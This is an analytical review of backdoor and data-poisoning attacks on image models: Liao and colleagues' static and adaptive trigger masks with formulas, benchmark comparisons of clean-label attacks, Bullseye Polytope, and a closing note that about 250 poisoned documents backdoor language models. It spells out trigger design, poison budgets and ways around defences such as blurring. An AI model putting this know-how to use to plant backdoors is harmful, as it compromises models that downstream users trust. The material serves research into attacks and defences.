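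Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million image-caption pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel patch, always in the top left corner of the image. Accuracy on ordinary images did not drop by a statistically significant amount.

The patch also made the features of different images more similar. Two ordinary images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means their features point in the same direction. Two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, whatever else they showed.

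Targeted poisoning of one chosen image needed much less poisoned data. Three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the dataset, made the model give that image the attacker's label in 40% of trials. This attack has no trigger, so the paper's figure of three pairs doesn't apply to backdoors.

Carlini and colleagues later estimated that an outsider could cheaply control 0.01% of a large dataset's images by buying expired domains. But few of those images would have captions that mention the target class, so the attacker would probably need many more than 300 addresses.

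This attacker also has much less control than someone who tampers with a finished model, and can't check the result or hide the backdoor before release. But the poisoned model comes from a trusted developer, so it has a valid signature and a matching hash.

The backdoor's effect is less certain when users build on the model. Carlini and Terzis trained a new linear classifier on the frozen features and found that the backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail in this classifier. They don't explain the difference. The encoder stays frozen in both cases, so the 50% success rate doesn't apply to a victim who retrains all the encoder's layers.

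## What did the direct comparison of the two settings find?

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the datasets, networks and triggers differ. Liao and colleagues tested both settings on the same road-sign data with the same two kinds of trigger. They trained some networks from scratch on poisoned data, and used poisoned data to update a network they had already trained. An attacker who knew neither the victim's data nor model reached a success rate of about 90% with 6,000 poisoned samples when the network was trained from scratch, and with only 1,500 when it was updated.

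The experiments don't establish that a pretrained model is easier to backdoor, because the two settings also differed in how often the network trained on each poisoned sample, when the team measured success, and how many samples they tried.

### The settings and the attacker's knowledge

The paper calls its two settings "backdoor injection before model training" (BIB) and "backdoor injection during model updating" (BID). BIB is offline poisoning of a model trained from scratch. BID covers online poisoning, which the main experiments simulate, and checkpoint tampering, which the team tried once on CIFAR-10. Training updates all the weights in both settings.

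Liao's team defines four levels of knowledge:

- **Full knowledge (FK):** the attacker knows the training data and the model.
- **Partial knowledge of data (PKD):** the attacker knows the training data but not the model.
- **Partial knowledge of the model (PKM):** the attacker knows the model but not the training data.
- **Minimal knowledge (MK):** the attacker knows neither and has to rely on similar images and a surrogate model.

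One passage in the paper swaps the names PKD and PKM, but the experiments use them as above. The team tested all four levels for attacks during updating. For attacks before training, they tested only PKD and MK, because they assumed that an attacker in that setting never knows the model.

### The static mask

Both triggers are masks, meaning small changes that the attacker adds to the pixel values of an image. The static mask is a regular grid of slightly brighter pixels. It divides the image into squares of r by r pixels and raises one pixel in each square, always in the same position:

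v(i, j) = a if (i + i₀) mod r = 0 and (j + j₀) mod r = 0, and 0 otherwise

Here v(i, j) is the change to the pixel in row i and column j, a is the intensity, and i₀ and j₀ set the position within the square. With r = 2 and a = 10, four neighbouring pixels with a brightness of 100 become 110, 100, 100 and 100. The mask changes 256 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image.

The attacker needs no model or data to make this mask. Liao and colleagues expected the mask to work because convolutional networks are good at detecting local patterns that repeat across an image.

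### The adaptive mask

The adaptive mask depends on the network. The attacker looks for one small change that moves every image of the source class closer to the boundary with the target class. The method extends work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others on universal adversarial perturbations, which don't push images toward a chosen label.

Let g(x) be the network's score for the target label on image x minus its score for the source class. As long as the network prefers the source class, g(x) is negative. Let w be the gradient of g, which gives the effect of each pixel on this gap. A small change r to the image changes g by about w · r, so the smallest change that closes the gap is

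r = |g(x)| w / ‖w‖²

The printed algorithm omits the factor w from the numerator, but the step needs it to have a direction. For an image with only two pixels, where g = −3 and w = (0.2, 0.1), ‖w‖² is 0.05 and r is (12, 6). This closes the gap because 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.

The attacker combines such steps into a single mask:

1. Start with a mask of zeros.
2. Add the current mask to an image from the source class and check how the network classifies it.
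3. If it doesn't get the target label, compute the smallest further change that would take it to the boundary, and add that change to the mask.
4. Cut back any value in the mask that exceeds a limit ξ in either direction.
5. Repeat with the other source images, and go through the whole set again until a fixed number of rounds is complete.

With ξ = 10, the change (12, 6) in the example becomes (10, 6). The gap is then −0.4, so the image is much closer to the boundary but still on the correct side. To poison the model, the attacker gives the masked images the target label, and training then has to move the boundary only a short way to fit them.

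An attacker who knows the model computes the mask on it directly. Otherwise, the attacker computes the mask on a surrogate model, relying on Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that such perturbations often transfer between networks.

### Does the adaptive mask need the poison?

An optimised trigger can work partly as an adversarial perturbation, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their first loss function. Liao and colleagues checked for this by adding adaptive masks to test images without poisoning the network:

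| Limit on the change to a pixel value | Success rate without poisoning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 28.4% |
| 30 | 74.7% |
| 40 | 90.8% |

The main experiments used a limit of 10, where poisoned networks gave success rates of 85% to 98%. Nearly all of that effect therefore came from the poisoning. An attacker could skip the poisoning by using a limit of 40, but the change would be easy to see.

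### The road-sign experiment

The main experiments used GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes. Liao's team made five extra versions of each of the 39,209 training images by rotating, scaling or shifting them, for a total of 235,254. They split these into a larger set of 211,734 images and a smaller set of 23,520, and kept another 12,630 images for testing. The split let them simulate attackers with and without access to the training data:

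| Setting | Data known to the attacker? | What the victim trains on | Where the attacker's images come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Yes | All 235,254 images | The same images |
| Before training | No | The larger set | The smaller set |
| During updating | Yes | Half of the 235,254 images for pretraining, the other half for updating | One half of the same images |
| During updating | No | Half of the larger set for pretraining, the other half for updating | The smaller set |

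In every case the victim held back 20% of the training data for validation.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's data still has a fairly large advantage in this experiment, because the smaller set comes from the same dataset as the victim's images. The paper doesn't say whether the split kept all versions of a photograph together, so the smaller set may also contain rotated copies of the victim's photographs. An attacker who had to photograph German road signs themselves would probably do somewhat worse.

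The victim's network and the surrogate were both small convolutional networks with three convolutional layers. The victim's network had one fully connected layer, and the surrogate, a version of LeNet-5, had two.

Each attack had one source class and one target label. The five attacks relabelled 60 km/h signs as 120 km/h, "no entry" as "ahead only", "keep right" as "keep left", "yield" as "dangerous curve to the right", and stop signs as a speed limit. The team chose some pairs at random and others because the signs looked similar or very different. The results are averages over the five pairs.

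Before training, the attacker added 4,000 to 10,000 poisoned samples to the dataset. The victim then trained for up to 20 epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. During updating, the attacker put 4 to 10 poisoned samples into each batch of 128. The team measured the results after 250 batches, by which point the attacker had used 1,000 to 2,500 poisoned samples.

The table gives the attack success rate at an intensity of 10. The figures in brackets are the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. "Fewest" means 4,000 samples before training or 4 per batch during updating, and "most" means 10,000 samples or 10 per batch.

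| Setting | Attacker knows | Adaptive, fewest | Adaptive, most | Static, fewest | Static, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Neither | 88.1% (0.41) | 91.6% (0.41) | 22.0% (0.84) | 50.9% (0.36) |
| Before training | Data | 94.8% (0.20) | 97.6% (0.26) | 72.1% (0.64) | 88.2% (0.82) |
| During updating | Neither | 85.1% (0.66) | 93.1% (1.16) | 51.5% (1.95) | 80.6% (3.10) |
| During updating | Model | 84.9% (0.62) | 95.2% (0.87) | – | – |
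| During updating | Data | 86.4% (0.50) | 91.5% (0.72) | 50.7% (1.30) | 87.7% (3.15) |
| During updating | Both | 94.0% (0.32) | 96.0% (0.35) | – | – |

The static mask has no results for an attacker who knows the model, because that knowledge wouldn't change the mask.

The adaptive mask did better than the static mask in every comparison, and its advantage was greatest when the attacker used few samples. It also reduced accuracy less during updating. The static mask reduced it by up to 3.15 points, enough for an owner to notice.

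The static mask's results are erratic. Before training, with the data known, 8,000 samples gave a success rate of 93.2%, but 10,000 gave only 88.2%. Similarly, 4,000 samples gave 72.1%, but 6,000 gave 62.9%. These differences are probably chance, because more poison shouldn't make a backdoor weaker, and with only five class pairs a single failure can lower an average a lot. The paper's text gives 88.22% as the static mask's best result and describes its success rate as staying just under 90%, although the paper's table includes the 93.2%.

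Liao and colleagues conclude that knowing the pretrained model makes little difference to the adaptive mask. Their results support this when the attacker doesn't know the data. With 4 samples per batch, the success rate was 84.9% for an attacker who knew the model and 85.1% for one who didn't. But when the attacker knew the data, also knowing the model raised the rate from 86.4% to 94.0% with 4 samples per batch and from 87.2% to 95.8% with 6. Knowing both was therefore an advantage for an attacker who could send only a few samples.

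### Why the training data mattered for the static mask

Knowing the training data helped the attacker most when using the static mask before training. With 4,000 samples, it raised the success rate from 22.0% to 72.1%. It made little difference during updating, and with 6 samples per batch the attacker without the data did slightly better (67.3% against 64.2%).

The team's explanation is that a network has to learn the mask when it trains on many different images carrying it, but can memorise the images instead when it keeps seeing the same few.

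The class sizes support this. The smaller set has 23,520 images in 43 classes, or about 547 per class, and all the poisoned samples for a pair come from one source class. If that class is of average size, an attacker limited to the smaller set would have to use each image about 11 times to reach 6,000 samples. Over 20 epochs, the network would train on each of these images about 220 times, always with the same false label. The full training set has about 5,470 images per class, so an attacker with access to it would need to repeat few of them.

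There may be a second reason, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the attacker takes images from the victim's own training set, the correctly labelled originals stay in it, as in *BadNets*, and the network can't fit both versions of a stop sign without detecting the mask. Images from outside the training set have no clean copies in it, so the network can memorise the poisoned versions without detecting the mask.

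Memorising matters less during updating because there is less time for it. With 6 poisoned samples per batch, 250 batches contain 1,500, so an attacker with 547 source images would use each about three times.

The adaptive mask depends less on variety. It already moves an image towards the target class, so the network only has to strengthen a response it partly has. When the backdoor was injected before training, the attacker's knowledge of the data raised the mask's success rate by at most about eight percentage points.

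### Did updating really need fewer samples?

Liao's team notes that injection during updating generally needed fewer samples. Their clearest case is the adaptive mask with minimal knowledge, where both settings gave a success rate of just over 90%. Some of the figures below come from the paper, and the rest are arithmetic on its figures:

| | Before training | During updating |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 90.61% | 90.03% |
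| Loss of clean accuracy | 0.28 points | 0.67 points |
| Poisoned samples | 6,000 | 1,500 (6 in each of 250 batches) |
| Injection rate in the paper | 2.8% of 211,734 images | 1.4% |
| Injection rate in the images the network trained on | About 3% | 4.7% of 32,000 images |
| Times the network trained on a poisoned sample | Up to 120,000 | 1,500 |

The paper doesn't explain the 1.4% figure, but it matches 1,500 samples divided by the 105,867 images in the half of the data reserved for updating. The network processed only 32,000 images during the update, in 250 batches of 128, and 1,500 is 4.7% of that number. An owner who inspected the incoming batches would therefore find that 4.7% of the images were poisoned, an average of 6 per batch.

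Measured this way, the updating attack used a higher concentration of poison than the attack before training, in which an average batch of 128 would have held about four poisoned samples. The updating attack used fewer poisoned samples in total because it ended sooner.

The 2018 paper's abstract gives an injection rate of "around 1%" for a success rate above 90%, apparently based on the 1.4%. The abstract of the 2020 conference version by Liao and colleagues still gives a success rate above 90% with minimal knowledge, but it describes the injection rate only as small and omits the earlier figure of less than 1% for the loss of accuracy.

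The two settings differ far more in how many times the network trained on poisoned samples than in how many poisoned samples were used. When the data was poisoned before training, the victim could train on all 6,000 poisoned samples 20 times. During updating, the 250 batches covered less than 40% of one pass through the new data, so the network trained on each poisoned sample only once. By this measure, the updating attack was up to 80 times as efficient, which suggests that a trained network can learn a backdoor very quickly. A network trained from scratch might also have learned it in the first few epochs, but the paper gives results only for the finished model.

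The ranges of sample numbers don't overlap either. The team tried at least 4,000 samples before training and at most 2,500 during updating, so nobody knows how 1,500 would have done before training. When the data was known, cutting the samples from 10,000 to 4,000 lowered the adaptive mask's success rate by less than three points, so considerably fewer might have been enough. Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch with about 75 samples, although their trigger was a visible patch.

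The total number of poisoned samples may still matter most to an attacker who has to get each one past a human checker, and 1,500 is clearly better than 6,000. The share of each batch matters more if the attacker controls only a small part of a data stream, since supplying 6 of every 128 images amounts to almost 5% of everything the victim collects during the attack.

### Accuracy and timing

The accuracy losses aren't directly comparable because the team used different baselines. They compared the network trained from scratch on poisoned data with one trained from scratch on clean data, but they compared the poisoned pretrained network with the same network before its update. The pretrained network's loss of 0.67 points therefore combines the effect of the poison with any effect that updating on 250 clean batches would have had.

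Liao and colleagues attribute the larger losses during updating to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old knowledge as it learns from new data. That may be right, but they would have needed to update a second copy of the network on clean data to show it. The losses varied with the trigger and the number of samples. With minimal knowledge and 10 samples per batch, for example, accuracy fell by 1.16 points with the adaptive mask and 3.10 with the static one, a difference that clean updates alone can't explain.

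The timing of the measurements also favours the updating attack. The team measured its success rate right after the 250 batches, while the attacker was still supplying poison, and they say the backdoor gradually disappears once the network receives only clean data. The 90.03% therefore describes a network that may still be updated, whereas the 90.61% for poisoning before training comes from a finished network that could go straight into use.

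The update was also mild, because the new images came from the same dataset and the same 43 classes as the old ones, so the network kept its last layer and its task. A developer who adapts a pretrained model to a new task changes much more, and this experiment can't show how many poisoned samples an attacker would need in that case.

### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, Liao and colleagues used only the static mask, with an intensity of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, to make a small convolutional network classify "0" as "2". When they poisoned the data before training, 10 poisoned samples among 55,000 images (less than 0.02%) were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, with no loss of accuracy. Poisoning during updating reached 100% with one poisoned sample per batch.

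The team thinks the attack was so easy because the digits are simple shapes on a plain black background. Even a change of 1 is a regular signal there, whereas in a photograph of a road sign it would be lost among the natural variations.

These results don't support the idea that attacking during an update takes fewer poisoned samples. The paper doesn't give the number of batches in the update, but at one poisoned sample per batch, an update of more than 10 batches would have used more poisoned samples than the attack before training.

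### CIFAR-10 and the temporary dip

For CIFAR-10, the team used a much deeper network, a version of VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers, and made it classify airplanes as birds. In this checkpoint-tampering attack, the attacker had a public pretrained model and its training data, and updated the model with 10 poisoned samples in every batch of 128. After about 500 batches, or about 5,000 poisoned samples, both masks had a success rate of over 98%, and accuracy was 0.5% lower than before.

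Progress was uneven:

1. The network learned the backdoor early on.
2. After a few more rounds of updates, its clean accuracy fell by roughly 8%.
3. Accuracy then recovered to about 93%, but the attack success rate dropped to 10%.
4. With further training, the success rate rose above 98% while accuracy stayed about the same.

Liao's team suspects that a network this deep is sensitive to small changes in its weights at first and needs more training to fit both the clean and the poisoned images, but they didn't test this. The first poisoned batches may have moved the boundary between airplanes and birds too far, so the network also misclassified ordinary images. The clean images would then have moved the boundary back, which would also have removed the backdoor until the network learned to tell masked airplanes from ordinary ones.

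The dip makes it risky to judge an attack by measuring it at one fixed time. If the team had stopped at the third stage, they would have recorded a failed attack. Their road-sign experiments all stopped at 250 batches, and the paper doesn't show how success and accuracy changed over those batches.

An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint can avoid the problem by continuing until both measures look good, as the team did here, but someone who poisons another developer's data stream can't choose when that developer saves or releases a model. The CIFAR-10 test also didn't include a victim fine-tuning the downloaded model, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

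### How well hidden are the masks?

Liao and colleagues compared the static mask at an intensity of 10 with the adaptive mask at 6 on two automatic measures, because these settings had similar success rates with 10 samples per batch. One measure was a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that stays almost the same when an image changes slightly. On average, images with the static mask matched the originals on 99.5% of the bits and images with the adaptive mask matched on 99.1%, a difference of less than one bit per image in each case. A website that used such a hash to detect swapped images, the more tolerant check that Carlini and colleagues considered, would probably accept images with either mask.

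For the other measure, the team split each image into frequencies and discarded the low ones, leaving the fine detail. The masked images were again very close to the originals. The two masks had about the same average strength, but the static mask's strength varied about eight times as much between frequencies as the adaptive mask's, because a regular grid puts its energy into a few of them. The team therefore considers the adaptive mask better hidden.

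They didn't ask people to look for the masks, so the claim that the triggers are hard to see is based on these measures and on sample images. The poisoned training images are also mislabeled, which someone checking the data could notice without seeing the mask.

### Blur, noise and other defences

Two simple defences were tested with the same two masks, again with 10 poisoned samples per batch. One defence blurred every test image with a filter 5 pixels wide, and the other added a random value between −20 and 20 to every pixel. Each lowered clean accuracy by about 1%.

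| Defence | Static mask, intensity 10 | Adaptive mask, intensity 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Almost no effect on attack success | Attack success fell by 34.6% |
| Random noise | Limited effect | Limited effect |

The team explains that blurring damages the adaptive mask's structure, so the mask no longer moves the image across the boundary. The comparison isn't quite fair to the adaptive mask, which was fainter in this test. The team also proposes that an attacker who knows about the defence could blur the poisoned samples before submitting them, so that the network learns the blurred mask, but doesn't report a test of this.

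The static mask's survival is odd, because a blur of that width should almost erase a grid that repeats every two pixels and leave little more than a brightening of about 2.5 on the scale of 255. Perhaps the network had learned to respond to that slight brightening, or blurring alone may have made it give more images the target label. The paper doesn't report how often blurred images without the mask received that label, which would help to settle this.

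Liao and colleagues also discuss three defences that they didn't try. One is for the owner to count the images in each class, since the attacker gives every poisoned sample the same label. They think this would have limited success, because the owner has to know how common each class should be and the attacker can keep the injection rate low. In their own experiments, though, the check might have worked well. The set of 211,734 images has about 4,900 per class on average, so 6,000 poisoned samples would more than double a target class of average size. In the stream, a batch of 128 holds about three images per class on average, and the attacker adds six.

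People could also label some of the images the model receives in use and look for a class it assigns too often. This takes a lot of work, and an attacker who rarely uses the trigger would leave few errors to find.

The last proposal is to examine the features in the network's later layers, where masked stop signs and genuine speed-limit signs may form two separate clusters even if they get the same label. The team calls this speculative, but later researchers addressed the same weakness. In *DEFEAT*, Zhao criticises earlier attacks for ignoring how abnormal their triggers look in a poisoned model's internal features, which leaves them open to detection. *DEFEAT* limits this abnormality during training, so the attacker needs some influence over the training process as well as the data.

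Both masks have another weakness, because every poisoned image for a given pair of classes carries the same mask. Li (2021), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers*, argues that existing defences worked mostly because an attack's poisoned images shared a trigger, which a defender could reconstruct from what the images had in common. Li's alternative gives each image its own faint pattern. Neither paper's criticism is a test of the two masks, but both are reasons to doubt that a trigger is safe from detection just because people can't see it.

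## Do attacks built for one setting work in the other?

Attacks built for one setting mostly fail in the other, at least when the poisoned images have to keep their correct labels and look almost unchanged. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) put six clean-label attacks through the same tests. It tried five of them on both a pretrained network with frozen features and networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, each of the five, including one designed for training from scratch, succeeded in fewer than 3% of the from-scratch trials.

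### Six attacks under the same rules

The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the pretrained setting, the victim took a network trained on CIFAR-100, froze its features and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch setting, the victim trained a network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. The injection rate was 1% in both settings.

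The attacker always prepared the poison on a ResNet-18. In the white-box test, the victim used the same network with the same weights. In the black-box test, the victim used a different convolutional network, either VGG11 or MobileNetV2. The from-scratch figures are averages over all three architectures.

Each result comes from 100 trials, each with random classes and a random test image. A trial succeeded if the model gave that image the attacker's label. Two of the attacks are backdoors, which add a 5-by-5-pixel patch to the test image, and the other four are targeted poisoning attacks.

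| Attack | Trigger? | Designed for | Pretrained, white-box | Pretrained, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (Saha and colleagues) | Yes | Pretrained | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor (Turner and colleagues) | Yes | From scratch | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | No | Pretrained | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Convex Polytope | No | Pretrained | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% |
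| Bullseye Polytope | No | Pretrained | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | No | From scratch | – | – | 26.0% |

Ordinary errors probably account for part of the lowest scores. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images was about 80% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would predict each wrong label about 2% of the time without any attack. The white-box figure for the hidden-trigger backdoor is also uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper lists 2% instead of 10%. Under these rules, the two backdoors may have had almost no effect in either setting.

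*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and others, introduced the gradient matching that Souri and colleagues later adapted for *Sleeper Agent*. Its attack succeeded 45% of the time when the victim trained a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had used, but only 25% of the time with MobileNetV2 and 8% with VGG11.

The results were different on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials, although it was designed for pretrained networks, and Witches' Brew succeeded in 32%. Both backdoors scored 0%. The team ran only 25 of these trials, with a standard error of about ten percentage points, so Bullseye Polytope's lead may be chance. The victim also used the same architecture as the attacker in every trial. Still, 44% is too high to be explained by ordinary classification errors, so an attack designed for pretrained networks can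 sometimes work on a model trained from scratch.

### Why Bullseye Polytope needs the exact network

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, extend the idea of feature collision from one poisoned image to several. The attacker picks a test image c and searches for poisoned images p₁ to pₖ that minimise

Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(c) − (φᵢ(p₁) + … + φᵢ(pₖ)) / k‖² / ‖φᵢ(c)‖²

where φᵢ gives the features computed by surrogate model i, and each poisoned image has to stay close to its original. The poisoned images then surround c in feature space, with c at their average.

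This works because the last layer is linear. Suppose it gives an image with feature vector φ the score s = w·φ + b and assigns the target label when s is positive. The score of an average feature vector is then the average of the scores. If five poisoned images score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, an image whose feature vector is the average of theirs scores 2.4 and also gets the target label, even though it never appeared in training.

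Convex Polytope, an earlier attack by Zhu and others, lets the attacker's program choose how much weight each poisoned image has in the average. The search can stop once c is just inside the region that the poisoned images enclose, so c can end up outside if the victim's features differ slightly from the surrogate's. Equal weights put c in the middle and cut the average time to make five poisoned images from Convex Polytope's 1,002 minutes to 47.

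Even an attack that aims for the middle of the region can fail when the network's weights change. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the poisoned images from the benchmark on another ResNet-18 with different weights. The success rate fell from 85% to 10%, about the same as the 9% on VGG11, so knowing the architecture helped very little without the weights. An attacker can't have a network's final weights before it is trained, so the 2.33% success rate against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising.

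The attacker can compensate to some extent by using more surrogates. In the attack's original experiments, the attacker had 18, trained on the same data as the victim's feature extractor. With five poisoned images among 500, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, averaged over eight victim networks. When the surrogates and the victim's extractor shared no training images, the success rate was 20% to 25%, even though the attacker's search ran longer.

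If the victim retrains all the weights, the attacker can match the features at several layers at once. In one test of this approach, the victim fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of cars, and the attack succeeded 51% of the time. Clean-label attacks can therefore work even when fine-tuning changes the pretrained network, but the attacker in that test knew the data used to pretrain it.

### Why the original papers reported higher scores

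Before running the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated a test from each of four original papers and then changed one condition at a time. The original tests gave success rates of 69% to 92%.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, recreated | 92% | 88% | 69% | 86% |
| Random flips and crops, usual training method | 51% | 12% | 11% | 1% |
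| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% | 59% | 10% |
| Frozen features from CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 25% | 2% |
| Victim's architecture unknown | 4% | 16% | 2% | 86% |
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | – | – | 33% | 97% |

The clean-label backdoor was originally tested on a model trained from scratch, where the attacker's architecture already differed from the victim's. Moving the attack to a pretrained network cut its success rate from 86% to 2%. This is the most direct evidence that an attack built for training from scratch can fail on frozen features, probably because those features can't adapt to the patch.

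The other three attacks were originally tested on victims that fine-tuned on images from the dataset used for pretraining. The feature collision test used the full CIFAR-10 training set for both stages, so it was closer to poisoning the last few epochs of a single training run. When the victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell by 76 percentage points for feature collision and by 44 for the hidden-trigger backdoor. It rose to 100% for Convex Polytope, so overlapping data doesn't always inflate an attack's success rate.

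Random flips and crops weakened every attack. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell to 1%, probably because the recreated test put the patch in only one corner. Turner and colleagues had found that putting it in all four corners helps the attack withstand flips and crops.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both backdoors with a 5 by 5 pixel patch. The hidden-trigger attack originally used an 8 by 8 patch, and its success rate more than halved with the smaller one. Increasing the patch from its original 3 by 3 helped the clean-label attack.

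Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticise the practice of testing on hand-picked pairs of classes, but their figures don't show that it inflated the results. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the original pair of frog and airplane, compared with 92% on random pairs, and Convex Polytope 83% compared with 88%. The chosen pair helped Bullseye Polytope a little. The attack made networks label frogs as ships 47% of the time, compared with an average of 41% over all 90 pairs.

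### Looser limits and false labels

The benchmark makes backdoor attacks harder because its limit on pixel changes applies to the training images after the attacker has added the patch. For the clean-label backdoor to work, the network must learn to respond to a patch that is almost invisible.

The older attacks still mostly fail when the limit is relaxed. Souri and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16, again poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and trained networks from scratch. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 4.1% of the time and the clean-label backdoor 3.7%, compared with 80.5% for *Sleeper Agent*. With the stricter limit of 8, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded 37% of the time when the attacker used the victim's architecture. A clean-label backdoor can therefore work from scratch under a tight limit if the attacker designs it for that setting.

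When a model is trained from scratch, attacks with false labels do much better than attacks with correct ones. Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 mislabelled images, less than a sixth of the benchmark's 500. False labels also worked well when Liao and colleagues updated all the weights of a trained network. The advantage is less clear with frozen features, since *BadNets* did hardly better than the hidden-trigger backdoor in the comparison by Saha and colleagues. The benchmark's low scores are thus a poor guide to what an attacker who controls the labels can do, except perhaps when the victim trains only the last layer.

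*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) proposes a defence and tests five attacks that poison a pretrained encoder and seven that poison the victim's own dataset, including *BadNets* and blended patterns with false labels. It uses five image datasets and a ResNet-18 as the standard encoder. In both groups of attacks the victim adapts a pretrained model, so the tests don't compare this setting with training from scratch.

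### One attack, planted in two ways

In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the team behind *PASTA*) planted the same kind of backdoor both by poisoning a training set and by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model. They wanted the backdoor to survive when a victim turns an image classifier into an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it. The trigger was meant to make the detector report an object, such as a banana, that isn't there.

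The attack uses an unusual trigger, a cartoon or other picture redrawn with the colours and textures of the target class. It is also unusual in that the attacker puts the trigger on a plain white background, instead of pasting it onto photographs of other things, and labels the result "banana". The network has nothing else in the image to associate with the label. This matters for a detector, which has to evaluate the trigger itself and not the whole scene.

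For the first route, the team added 1,300 of these images to ImageNet, 0.1% of the training set, and trained a ResNet-50 on it. They then froze the network and trained a detector on top with clean images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The trigger made the detector falsely detect a banana 99% of the time. The rate was 88% on detection images from ImageNet.

The same experiments show how well simple false-label attacks work on a large dataset, and how little of that carries over to another task:

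| Attack, with 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned | Success in classification | Success in detection on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 81.8% | 0.01% |
| Blended pattern | 99.4% | 0.03% |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 100% | 88.2% |

The white background contributed a great deal. When the team pasted their trigger onto ordinary photographs instead, success in detection was only 20%.

For the second route, they fine-tuned two clean vision transformers, which were too large for them to train from scratch, on a 0.1% sample of ImageNet. They give the overall injection rate as 0.02%. If that refers to the whole of ImageNet, it is about 256 images, or a fifth of the fine-tuning images. The attacker then publishes the model, so this is checkpoint tampering. Detectors built on the two models falsely detected a banana in COCO images 52.9% and 55.6% of the time.

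The success rate in classification was 100% for both transformers, but this is not evidence of a backdoor, because one of them had also scored 100% before the attack. A classifier already labels a picture with the colours and textures of a banana as a banana. The success rate on the detector is better evidence, because it rose from 0.7% to 52.9%. Fine-tuning lowered that transformer's clean accuracy by four points, while the ResNet-50 lost less than one point compared with a network trained on clean data.

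The gap between 99% and 53% doesn't establish that poisoning from scratch is the stronger route, because the attack on the pretrained model used a different architecture and, if the estimate above is right, about a fifth as many poisoned images. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 encoder that had learned from unlabelled images, using all 1,300 poisoned images, and success in detection on COCO was 37.6%. That comparison is also inconclusive, because the kind of pretraining and the loss were different. The attack worked by both routes, which is true of few attacks, but its success rate fell below 20% after six epochs when the victim retrained part of the network itself.

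### Does the number or the share of poisoned images decide success?

Most papers state the attacker's budget as a percentage. Abbasi and colleagues still define it that way in their 2025 survey. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage is enough by keeping it at 1% while they enlarged the dataset:

| Poisoned images / training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Clean-label backdoor |
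|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 26% | 6% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 50% | 10% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 56% | 4% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 59% | 30% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 53% | 92% |

When the dataset size changed but the share of poison stayed the same, the clean-label backdoor went from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, while Convex Polytope did the reverse. A result such as "92% with 1% poison" therefore means little without the dataset size. In a repeat of the test under the benchmark's rules, the attacks' success rates again changed in different ways.

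Poisoning more of a fixed-size dataset didn't reliably help either. With 250 poisoned images among 2,500, feature collision rose to 93% in the white-box test, but the hidden-trigger backdoor stayed at 10% and the clean-label backdoor at 1%, so a larger budget may not help an attack that doesn't suit the setting.

Neither experiment separates number from share, because the first changes the amount of clean data along with the number of poisoned images, and the second changes number and share together. Some arithmetic shows why the answer may depend on how the victim trains. Suppose a dataset of n images contains N poisoned ones. Over E epochs, the network trains on poisoned images

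N × E times

whatever the size of n. If the victim instead stops after S batches of B images, the expected number is

S × B × N / n

which depends on the share. With 500 poisoned images and 100 epochs, the network meets poison 50,000 times whether the dataset has 50,000 images or 500,000. With a fixed number of batches, the larger dataset cuts this to a tenth. The number should therefore matter more when a model trains for many full passes, and the share more when an update is short.

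The clearest experiments so far are on language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports results for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with larger models trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that disrupts the model's output, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

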